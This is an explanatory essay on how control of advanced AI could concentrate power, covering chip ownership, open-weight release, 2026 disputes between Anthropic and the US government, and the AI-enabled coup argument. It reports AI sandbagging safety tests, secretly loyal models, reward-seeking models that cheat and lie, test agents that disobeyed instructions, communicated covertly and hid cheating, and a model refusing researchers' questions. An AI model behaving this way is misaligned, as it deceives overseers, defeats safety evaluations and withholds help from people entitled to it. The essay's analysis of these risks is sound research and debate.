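# Concentration of power through control of advanced AI, and whether open release spreads or shifts it

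## What does it mean to control an AI system, and when is power concentrated?

Power would be concentrated through advanced AI if control of the most capable systems let a small number of people decide matters that affect whole societies, while everyone else had little means of stopping or removing them. A few companies build nearly all frontier models (the most capable general AI models of their time), and a few governments have legal authority over those companies. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download. Supporters see this as a check on the power of that small group. Critics answer that it helps attackers, or that it leaves the real sources of power in the same hands. Much of the dispute depends on what a person controls when they control an AI system, which in turn depends on how such a system is made.

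### How a model comes to exist

A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units. It stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each unit affects the next. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped prepare, describes how developers set these weights. In training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. The main stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning is a much shorter round of further training on chosen examples, which adapts the model to a task or teaches it to refuse certain requests. Inference is running the finished model. Like training,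 it uses compute, or processing capacity, and models that reason step by step before answering use more.

Training a model is expensive, but copying its weights is nearly free. A model with hundreds of billions of weights fits in a file of several hundred gigabytes, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, a newsletter article of June 2026, and fine-tuning such a model for a specialised task can take hours on a single high-end chip. Running one copy costs little compared with training, though running a million copies does not. Someone who obtains the file therefore gets a trained model without having paid to train it, but still has to find the machines to run it.

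### Five points of control

Control of an AI system starts with chips and data centres, which limit how large a model anyone can train and how many copies anyone can run. Their owners can refuse a customer or limit how much computing power the customer gets. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a cloud market that has consolidated around a few providers, so even a company with its own model may depend on one of them.

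Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and enough hardware can run the model without being monitored, which is why developers of closed models (models that outsiders can use only through a service) guard the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, though they cite research that casts doubt on whether AI data centres could hold off the best-resourced attackers.

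Controlling the training process means controlling the data, the code, the methods and the staff who know how to combine them. Whoever has this control decides what the model will do and refuse to do, and can make the next model. They could also give the model a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. Researchers have already trained models with hidden objectives, but the examples so far are basic and easy to detect, according to *Extreme power concentration*, an analysis by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

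Control also includes setting the terms of access: the price, the permitted uses, the monitoring, and the right to end the arrangement. AI Central reported that when Anthropic retired two of its Claude models in June 2026, every application built on them had to move to another model or break. Krikorian (2026) points out in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* that the power to revoke access comes from the service contract, not the model, so it reaches only a developer's own customers. Krikorian is chief technology officer of Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, but the point holds regardless of the campaign's merits.

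A state can use law to restrict the sale of chips, order a company to hand over its weights, set conditions on training or ban a service. Legal terms have much less effect where nobody can enforce them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's downloadable models although Meta's licence forbade military use.

Some of these positions give their holder only a veto. The owner of a data centre can stop a model from running there but cannot use that power to change its answers. The company that trained the model can change its answers but still needs the data centre to run it. As long as different parties hold these positions, each can obstruct the others. The worry about concentration is that one party will gain enough of them to act without anyone else's consent.

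### Three tests, and three cases

Power is concentrated when a few people can decide matters that affect many, and outsiders have little ability to stop or remove them. Each of these conditions is a matter of degree. 80,000 Hours is concerned with the extreme case, in which a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future without effective oversight. The world is far from that today. By the same organisation's figures, Walmart, the company with the largest revenue, has revenue equal to about 0.6% of world GDP, and even this overstates its share of the economy because revenue includes what it pays its suppliers.

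Whether power over AI is concentrated depends mostly on who can stop the people who hold it. A dozen people on a central bank's committee may set interest rates for an entire country, yet hardly anyone calls this a seizure of power, because a legislature can rewrite the bank's mandate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that neither narrow nor wide access to AI is safe in itself, and that anyone who predicts catastrophe from concentration must explain why the available means of correction would fail.

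A large market share gives an AI company market power, but does not by itself give it power over a society. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate by Tully and colleagues (2025) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through paid interfaces. A few executives at each company set prices, decide which uses are permitted and choose when to withdraw a model. These decisions affect their customers considerably, but other people only slightly. Customers can move to a rival, courts can hear complaints, and regulators can intervene. A company would come closer to having power over a society if its customers could no longer leave, or if a government came to depend on it for revenue or administration.

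A government may own no chips and employ no AI researchers and still be able to commandeer a model, along with the chips and researchers behind it. It could then decide a very wide range of matters, because it already has police, an army and a tax office that could use the model. How few people decide depends on whether the order needs a vote in the legislature or one signature. How concentrated the power is also depends on whether courts can review the order and voters can remove those who gave it, so two states with the same powers of requisition can differ greatly. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* treats elections as a way for the governed to restrict what their rulers can do. It observes that rulers can also restrict the governed, for instance by limiting speech, and that AI is likely to help the side that has more of it.

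The third case is a person whose orders an AI workforce obeys. It is hypothetical, and it does worst on every test. Large undertakings have always needed many people. 80,000 Hours gives figures of 130,000 for the Manhattan Project at its peak and 1.5 million for Amazon today. Workers can refuse, resign, strike or talk to a journalist, so leaders have had to persuade enough of them that the work is acceptable. If AI systems did the work, a leader would not need to persuade them. One person would decide, the scope would be whatever the AI workforce could accomplish, and no human workers would be there to object. Controlling the channel through which the systems take instructions might be enough, without owning a data centre or holding office. This case assumes that the systems obey, and 80,000 Hours notes that would-be usurpers who doubted this might hesitate to rely on them.

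### From internal use to open source

Developers choose how much of a model to release. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release, from fully closed to fully open, and a tension between concentrating power and reducing risk across the whole range. Bengio and colleagues use a similar scale, and most of the examples below are theirs.

| Level of access | What an outsider can do | What the developer can still do | Example |
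|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing | Everything, including keep the model's existence secret | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted application | Use the model through the developer's own app or site | Monitor, filter, change or withdraw it | Midjourney v7 |
| Paid programming interface (API) | Build products that send requests to the model | The same, with other firms' products now dependent on it | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
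| API with fine-tuning | Adapt the model's behaviour without holding its weights | The same | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Downloadable weights | Run, copy and alter the model on any sufficient hardware | Enforce a licence where courts allow; release newer versions | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
| Open source | Also study how the developer made it, and rebuild it | Release newer versions | OLMo (AI2) |

Developers can also move along the scale in stages, opening a model to progressively larger groups. They can reverse these steps down to the fourth row. They cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, although, as Bengio and colleagues add, hosting sites can take a model down, which puts it out of reach of many casual users. The top row is easy to overlook because it leaves little public trace. 80,000 Hours reports that companies already deploy some unreleased models, so a comparison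 of published models can understate what the leading developers have.

"Open-weight" and "open-source" belong to different rows, though people often use them as synonyms. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever else the developer withholds. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires more in its 2024 *Open Source AI Definition*. Anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose, so the developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. According to the Open Source Initiative, when volunteers tested existing models against the definition, OLMo and Pythia passed, but Meta's Llama 2, X's Grok and Mistral's Mixtral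 did not. BLOOM's developers had published its weights, data and code, but it did not pass because of its licence. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data information the definition requires.

Some advocates of openness also criticise the definition, because it lets a developer withhold training data that it cannot legally share, such as medical records, if it describes the data in detail. The security writer Bruce Schneier argues in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* that training data is the source code of a neural network, so a definition that allows secret data makes no sense. The Open Source Initiative replies that people who modify a model do not usually work from the raw data, and that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. The G7 governments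 gave each position its own tier in a common vocabulary of 2026, with "Open Source AI with Open Data" at the top and "Open Source AI" below it. Two lower tiers divide downloadable models by licence. According to the Open Source Initiative, which advised on the text, "Open Weights" means an open-source licence and "Weights Available" means a proprietary one.

A user who has a model's weights can run and alter the model but, as Özcan and colleagues stress, cannot reproduce it from scratch without the code and data. The user therefore still depends on someone else for the next model.

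### Two claims about open release

Supporters of open release argue that it spreads power by giving people their own copies of a model's weights. A provider that rents out access to a model can withdraw it, raise the price, or forbid certain uses and record attempts at them, but it can't do any of this to someone who has a copy. Once thousands of organisations in many countries have copies, no company or government can take the capability away from all of them, and anyone who hopes to dominate others with AI will face others who have it too. Hrant Kostanyan, who works on governance at the AI developer Reflection, makes the economic version of this argument in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026).

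The opposing claim is that open release moves power to whoever holds the other inputs, which are chips, electricity, data, customers, and the money to train a successor. These remain scarce when everyone has the weights, while the weights themselves no longer confer an advantage. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) expects those who accumulate the most computing power to gain nearly exclusive control over AI models. Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (2026) predicts two tiers, with customisable models used throughout the economy while ownership of the strongest systems and the infrastructure stays at the top. It notes that the first signatories of a July 2026 letter in favour of open weights included Nvidia, which sells the chips that downloaded models run on, and Microsoft,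 which rents them out.

These claims conflict less than they appear to, because much depends on whether power comes from having a capable model at all or from having more of that capability than anyone else. Some downloadable models run on a laptop, but Moonshot's Kimi, which Krikorian mentions, has 2.8 trillion weights and would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte per weight. A release gives a small organisation real independence if a modest model meets its needs, but very little in a contest decided by who can run ten million copies.

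People who say that openness "democratises" AI tend to treat several different goals as one. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the democratisation of use, development, profits and governance, and warns that these can conflict. Three of them are outcomes that bear directly on power: who gets to use AI, who earns from it, and who decides what happens with it. Development is better seen as a route to these outcomes, since people may build or adapt a model to use it, to sell it, or to have a say in decisions about AI.

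The use of AI can spread without the profits spreading too. Krikorian reports, from Mozilla's own research, that open models do about a third of the world's AI work but collect about four percent of the revenue. The revenue share leaves out what users save by not paying, but it does show that widely used models can earn little. Profits can also spread without decision-making power, as when a government taxes an AI company and pays everyone a dividend but the company still chooses what to build.

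Deciding how one's own AI system works is different from having a say over the systems that others build and use. Mozilla describes a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that builds its own speech models under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. The broadcaster gains real autonomy over its own system, but it has no more say than before over what a frontier developer trains next or how a state uses the result, which are the decisions the three tests concern. Conversely, a legislature could bind the developer of a closed model even if the weights were never released. Releasing weights is also a developer's decision. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes staged release, controlled access and the other options as choices a developer makes about its own interface. A handful of executives can make a model permanently available to millions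 of people without giving them a say in the decision.

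## Who controls the most capable AI systems today?

Five American companies own most of the world's AI chips, and a similar number of developers train the most capable models. Only Google and Meta clearly belong to both groups. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the computing power they use, some of it from direct rivals. Developers decide who may use their models and for what, but the US government overrode or punished such decisions twice in 2026. It forced one model off the market for almost three weeks, and it tried to shut a company out of public contracts because the company had set limits on military use.

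### Chips and money

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned an estimated 71% of global AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. The estimate is rough. It is based on Nvidia's disclosures, analysts' estimates and companies' capital spending, and Epoch AI's newsletter gave the share as about two-thirds. Epoch AI put the combined share of Chinese companies at just over 5%, less than that of any one of the largest American owners. On 19 November 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, said that five technology companies owned more than 70% of global capacity. The Straits Times' *AI being run in a ‘mediaeval’ way*, which reported the speech, gives no source for his figure, but it matches Epoch AI's estimate, which was nearly a year old by then.

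These figures show who owns chips, which differs from who uses them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how much computing power the five developers with the most had available at the end of 2025, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip.

| Developer | Estimated compute, end of 2025 | Who owns the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million H100s | Mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
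| Anthropic | 1 million or more | Mainly Google and Amazon |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | Mostly xAI itself |
| Google DeepMind | Perhaps slightly under half of Google's total of about 4 million in operation | Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Unclear, probably less than OpenAI | Mostly Meta |

Epoch AI calls these estimates tentative. It estimates that the five together probably used less than half of the world's operating AI chips, and that OpenAI alone used 10% to 15%. Much of the rest probably ran smaller developers' models, open-weight models and social media recommendation systems. Türk's five owners therefore to a large extent rent out their chips, and their power over other developers is mainly the power to refuse to rent to them. Developers also rent from rivals. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre and part of a second.

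The developers' share of computing power may grow. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in 2025, while the world's total tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the total and kept up that pace, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Epoch AI offers this as a naive illustration, since it leaves out whether anyone can pay for the chips. Capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, about 3% of US GDP, and already took most of the operating profits of the companies leading the construction. Once the developers had used up the spare capacity, fourfold growth would require that spending to more than double every year.

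The evidence on what it costs to train one frontier model is weaker. The *International AI Safety Report* gave a figure of hundreds of millions of dollars. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, says the full cost is in the billions, but he gives no source and is campaigning for a publicly supported research commons. The figures may differ because a full cost could include failed experiments and salaries. OpenAI's total computing budget gives a better idea of the barrier to entry. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, though this covers running models as well as training them.

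There is no agreed count of frontier developers. Epoch AI chose the five developers on its list for their computing power, warns that they may not have the five best models, and knows little about the in-house efforts of Microsoft and Amazon. Whether a Chinese developer such as DeepSeek counts as a frontier developer depends on whose tests one trusts. Free Press Journal's *AI Power Concentrated In Private Firms Poses Strategic Challenge For Western Governments* (2026) reports that a US government testing centre placed DeepSeek's best model much further behind the American leaders than DeepSeek's own results did.

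### Choosing the users

In April 2026 Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from the public, partly because the company judged the model too good at getting past cybersecurity defences. It gave selected partners access for defensive work through Project Glasswing. According to a federal court order of August 2026, Anthropic briefed senior US officials first and later extended access to government bodies. The order cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA were beginning to use the model. OpenAI made a similar choice in September, announcing that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities of its new model GPT-6 Astra, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

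There is a reasonable case for giving defenders a head start on a tool that finds security flaws, but doing so means a private company decides which organisations get to repair their software first, and those left out have no obvious place to appeal.

Anthropic went further with Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class that it released to the public on 9 June 2026. The system card, a safety document published with the model, said that Fable 5 would give weaker help with some requests related to advanced AI development, without telling users (quoted in a blog post, Willison 2026). Anthropic could weaken the help by altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal processing as it worked, or applying a small piece of extra training. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says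 its AI will now tell users*, describes a silent switch to a less capable model instead, but the system card says Fable 5 would not fall back to another model.

A small share of traffic can matter a great deal if it comes from people trying to build competing systems. Secrecy made the restriction worse than a refusal, because researchers who don't know an answer was weakened may blame the idea they are testing instead of trying another model. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the approach "shockingly hostile", The Decoder reported. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that if the aim was to slow down AI that improves AI, the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier research and let everyone else have it. Konwinski objected that Anthropic had assumed the decision was its to make.

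Anthropic backed down on secrecy within about a day. Flagged requests would now visibly go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and software developers would receive a reason for each refusal. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez. But Anthropic kept the restriction itself. Its terms forbid customers to use its models to create competing AI systems, which it says is standard in the industry, and it said it did not want to help foreign adversaries improve their chips. Public criticism worked quickly here, but it was only possible because Anthropic had disclosed the policy, which customers would otherwise have struggled to detect.

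### The suspension of Fable 5

Three days after Fable 5 launched, the US Department of Commerce barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using it or the more powerful Mythos 5. The ban covered some of Anthropic's own employees. The order used export-control powers, which normally restrict what leaves the country. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, notes that a US official confirmed the department's role, and devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public, a US government order* names Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as the signatory. The order did not require a general shutdown, but Anthropic disabled both models for every customer because, it said, it could not otherwise be sure of complying.

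The reasons are known mainly from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, but it understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass the model's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Anthropic said it had reviewed a demonstration, which exposed a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. It added that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Customers regained access on 1 July, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

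A single department had cut off users around the world in one evening, without a public hearing. Emanuele Rossi of the Politeia Research Foundation, whose article the Free Press Journal summarises, concludes that America's allies are building their security around models they do not own and cannot be sure of keeping. The order worked because the models ran on machines that Anthropic could switch off or close to customers. It could not have stopped people from running a model they had already downloaded.

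### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The other intervention grew out of a contract. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the defence department, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two prohibitions. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. Judge Rita Lin set out these undisputed facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

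At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from sensitive contracts, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Lin later remarked that these threats were inconsistent, since one treats the company as a danger and the other as indispensable. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts.

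Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the measures were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism, that Anthropic had no proper chance to respond beforehand, and that Hegseth had no authority to impose a boycott on contractors. By her account, once the Pentagon has a copy of Claude running on its systems, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. The contract prohibited surveillance, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing that prohibition. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with a deployed model.

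The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the second statute. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that two of three judges upheld the designation on 25 September. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the results differ partly because the two laws are worded differently. The first concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the second covers manipulation by "any person", and the majority concluded that the second does not require the government to show hostile intent. The majority found it sufficient that the way Anthropic trained Claude might restrict what the military could do with it. It also found that Anthropic was designated because it refused a contract term, not because of its public statements. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies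 Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency. Lin's order describes what appears to be the same episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model and worked with Anthropic to fix the problem. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent under both laws.

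On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Until that changes, the Pentagon can order contractors to stop using Anthropic's products in their Pentagon work. Lin's ruling blocks the wider measures, including the ban across all federal agencies.

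In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute supporting the government, Thayer (2026) argues that a military cannot plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. This is a serious point, since few people would want a company's executives to choose a country's wars. But the Pentagon could have protected itself by buying from someone else, as Lin said it was free to do. The attempt to cut Anthropic off from unrelated customers went well beyond that, and it showed other developers what might happen if they refused. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer sees broad implications even in the narrower designation. It asks whether a cloud company that threatened to end its service over unpaid bills would now count as a security risk too.

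### A voluntary accord

The same government has been much more lenient about general rules. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of the largest AI companies signed an accord at the White House. The White House released an excerpt, which Görgen (2026) describes in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, an opinion piece hostile to the accord. The excerpt encourages companies to set up internal controls during training, appoint a team to prevent unintended intrusions by AI systems, and hire an outside auditor. The auditor would report to an independent committee. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta explained that this committee would be each company's board of directors. No public authority receives the reports or can impose a penalty, and the signatories called their commitment "morally binding". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also been planning their own standards body, to open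 by early 2027.

Regulators have other tools. Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) that an official of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition and consumer law, had confirmed an industry-wide investigation. But the government's strongest actions of 2026 came from the president and his officials and targeted a single company, Anthropic. Such power can stop a developer, but its use depends on what the people in office want. The public has little assurance that they will use it against a company they favour or refrain from using it against a critic.

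### What restrains the holders

Some prominent figures think almost nothing limits the power of those who control AI. Türk said that a select few govern AI "in an almost mediaeval way", with virtually no checks, participation or accountability. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, told The Economist that future generations would be astonished by how much authority the heads of AI companies had gathered, according to BOL News. He named Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, and called on governments to do more oversight. Türk's claim goes too far if he means it literally, since courts, customers and officials all obstructed AI companies during 2026. His complaint about participation is harder to answer, because none of the people who decided on Mythos, the hidden limits in Fable 5 or the accord had to ask those affected.

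Competitors limit a developer's power over its customers, but they also make its refusals less effective. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised the same concerns, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. One company's limit on military use will therefore hold only if its competitors or a legislature also impose it.

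Staff have spoken up with little visible effect. In March 2026 employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief with the appeals court in support of Anthropic, their competitor, but the court later upheld the designation. Görgen cites a New York Times report that OpenAI employees had warned, months before a serious security incident in July 2026, that the company was not adequately monitoring new models during tests. Managers replied that testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule.

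Developers cannot do without investors' money, but investors might not use this influence to demand restraint. Several investor groups backed Anthropic in court. But Anthropic told the court that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, and a company preparing to sell shares to the public has strong reasons to avoid risking that much again. Pressure from investors could as easily lead a developer to accept the next government's terms as to resist them.

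Courts offered the strongest protection, but it was slow and partial. A preliminary order in California held off the broadest measures against Anthropic for more than five months before the final ruling, but the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation during a war. Judges also rule only on the claims before them. They could decide whether the government had punished Anthropic unlawfully, but nobody had asked them whether Anthropic should choose who uses Mythos.

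Suppliers could stop an AI developer faster than any court could. OpenAI and Anthropic would be in serious trouble if their cloud providers withdrew. Those providers depend on Nvidia, which has said that four or five customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Each company would lose heavily by cutting off another, which protects them all against sudden exclusion. Outsiders have much less protection, because companies that profit from one another's growth have little reason to object to how any of them uses its power.

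## How could control of AI become control over a society?

Rulers depend on the cooperation of many people, and some researchers fear that an obedient AI workforce would end that dependence. The most detailed version of this argument is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-run effects of AI. It concerns seizures of state power by small groups that rely on AI instead of the human supporters earlier plotters needed.

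The argument has four premises: rulers now need the cooperation of many people, AI could replace those people, whoever trains or commands the AI could decide whose orders it follows, and a few people could have the best systems to themselves. Some routes to power don't require all four. A president whose robot army obeyed him personally could seize his country even if foreign rivals had equally good AI, and a company with far better AI than anyone else might not need an army's robots.

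### Why rulers need other people

Even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, civil servants to govern and workers to run the economy, so power is spread among people who could withhold their help. *Extreme Power Concentration: A Map and Research Directions*, a LessWrong post by a member of EuroSafeAI, explains that political scientists often describe a coup as a coordination game. Each soldier wants to end up on the winning side, so he acts on what he expects the others to do. Plotters therefore try to make success look inevitable. In an established democracy, soldiers expect one another to stay loyal to the constitution, and coups hardly ever happen. The post adds that democracies also rely on professional norms and vetoes spread across many institutions, and that all these protections assume a usurper needs many people to cooperate.

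History gives some reason to doubt that this protection is strong. Forethought itself counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, some carried out by a few battalions. Human soldiers have also obeyed monstrous orders. The Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. 80,000 Hours uses this example to show what unchecked rulers can do, but it also shows that their followers will carry out such orders.

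The small coups are a weaker objection to the premise than they look. A few battalions succeed when the rest of the army stands aside, so the plotters still depended on thousands of people deciding not to intervene. The massacres are a stronger objection, because they show that the need for cooperation restrains rulers well in some societies and very badly in others. If AI removed that need, the societies where it restrains rulers best would lose the most protection.

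### Could AI replace them?

The coup report deals with AI that surpasses top human experts in weapons development, strategic planning, public administration, persuasion and cyber offence, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers and manual workers. In April 2025, the report described this as far beyond the systems of the day. Such systems would be powerful, according to the report, because they would be numerous, fast and skilled, and one system could do a month's or even a year's worth of human thinking in a day. By the report's calculation, if AI ran as efficiently as a human brain by 2030, one company could run 1 to 10 billion copies, each working about five times a person's hours, which is equivalent to 5 to 50 billion workers. That result depends mostly on the efficiency assumption. For physical work, the report cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour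 to operate and could cost less than $1 an hour once mass-produced.

Nobody knows when, or whether, AI will be able to do all this. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could perform every human task by 2047, and a 50% chance that it could automate every occupation by 2116. The two questions sound nearly identical, so the 69-year gap between the answers suggests that the respondents had no firm view. People who regard AI as a normal technology add that institutions take decades to reorganise around an invention, and armies have particular reason to be careful with weapons that act on their own.

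Forethought replies that competition could overcome this caution. A government that expects its rival to field autonomous weapons will worry more about losing a war than about a coup, because a coup will seem theoretical until it happens. A coup also would not require automating the whole army, since a few battalions have carried out coups in the past.

Partly automating an army would reduce the number of accomplices a plotter needs, perhaps by a lot, but not to zero. The remaining human units may not stand aside, and the technicians who keep the machines running could stop doing so. Something similar holds for offices. 80,000 Hours thinks AI may take over entry-level white-collar jobs first, which would leave managers overseeing AI agents. A leader would then have fewer people to win over, but they would be senior people who understood what was going on.

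### Whose orders would the systems follow?

The first of Forethought's three risk factors is open loyalty to the head of an institution. Forethought does not expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal by default, since lawyers, legislators and journalists would press for systems that obey the law, but it worries about how the details would be settled. A company might train its AI engineers to follow any legal instruction because managers thought further ethical limits would slow the work. An army might train its robots to obey both the law and the head of state without deciding which comes first when the two conflict.

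That decision is hard even for people who want to get it right. In a constitutional crisis, authorities disagree about what the law requires, and a machine may lack the context to determine which of them is right. Few officers would want a weapon that refuses orders it classifies as illegal. Yet some human soldiers do refuse orders they believe are illegal, and an army that replaced them with machines that always obey would lose this check without a vote to remove it.

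The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is a mild example of the pressures involved. Stead and Hobbs call it a "warning shot" in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. The appeals court accepted that the limits Anthropic had trained into Claude could justify excluding the company from defence work. That gives other suppliers a commercial reason to train their models to comply. But the Pentagon asked for all lawful uses, which is far short of asking for a model loyal to the president or the defence secretary.

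The second risk factor is secret loyalty, and Forethought considers the head of a leading AI company the person most likely to create it. If he had replaced most of the company's researchers with AI systems that followed his instructions, he could tell them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, and those models could make their successors loyal to him too. Years later, the company or its customers might use one of those successors to design military systems. An army that bought those systems could test them thoroughly and still miss the problem, because the tampering happened long before the sale and the best tools for finding it might come from the same company.

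Today a developer would need many skilled people to build a hidden loyalty into a model, and one of them would probably talk. Automated research would remove that obstacle. It is much less clear that the loyalty would stay hidden, since detection methods will improve too. Forethought concedes this, but points out that auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are auditing, or may not get to see the training data and the model's inner workings.

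All of this assumes that developers can make a model lastingly loyal to anyone, and there is good reason to doubt that. Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that current training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Penalising a model for cheating sometimes teaches it to cheat more cleverly, and he thinks no available fix is dependable yet. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and used to lead safety work at the US government's main AI agency. One of his examples is the July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents broke instructions, communicated covertly and hid their cheating. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues that there is little evidence the agents had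 any will of their own, but someone trying to seize power with such agents would care only that they had disobeyed.

Unreliable AI would deter people from seizing power only if they knew it was unreliable. Forethought considers the case in which an AI system only appears loyal. Plotters might then take over the state and hold it for a while, until the AI took it from them.

### Who would have the best systems?

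The third risk factor is exclusive access to powerful AI. Access could narrow because there are fewer developers or because fewer people inside each developer can use its best models. Rising costs might drive companies out of the race, and a government worried about spies and terrorists might merge the remaining ones into a single national project. According to Forethought, as of April 2025 only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a demanding test of scientific knowledge. Inside a company, ordinary staff might lose access to the most dangerous capabilities for good security reasons. A chief executive or head of state might still insist on using them without limits or monitoring, and researchers whom AI had replaced would not be there to notice.

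Forethought accepts that a small group would struggle to take over a country if everyone had the same capabilities, because different groups could keep one another in check. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, says that the leading companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have stayed within a few months of one another for about two years. She worries that if AI greatly accelerated AI research, a company with a short lead could end up with systems so far ahead that neither ordinary institutions nor other companies' models could defend against them. Whether leads would grow like this is disputed.

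Restricted access has not yet become exclusive access in Forethought's sense, which would require a company to tell almost nobody about its model. Anthropic briefed officials about Claude Mythos Preview and shared it with outside partners, so those left out were at a disadvantage but hardly under one person's control.

An AI model with a secret loyalty could give one person exclusive access to its full abilities while other customers believed they had the same access. Forethought describes a system that fully helps the person it secretly serves, does slightly worse work for all other users, and deliberately performs badly on safety tests to hide what it can do.

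Publishing a model's weights would do more to address exclusive access to AI than to address AI systems that are loyal to one person. Rivals could run the same model, so its developer would lose most of the advantage of having it. But having a copy of the software would do little to help soldiers facing robots that obeyed one person.

### Seizing a state with military AI

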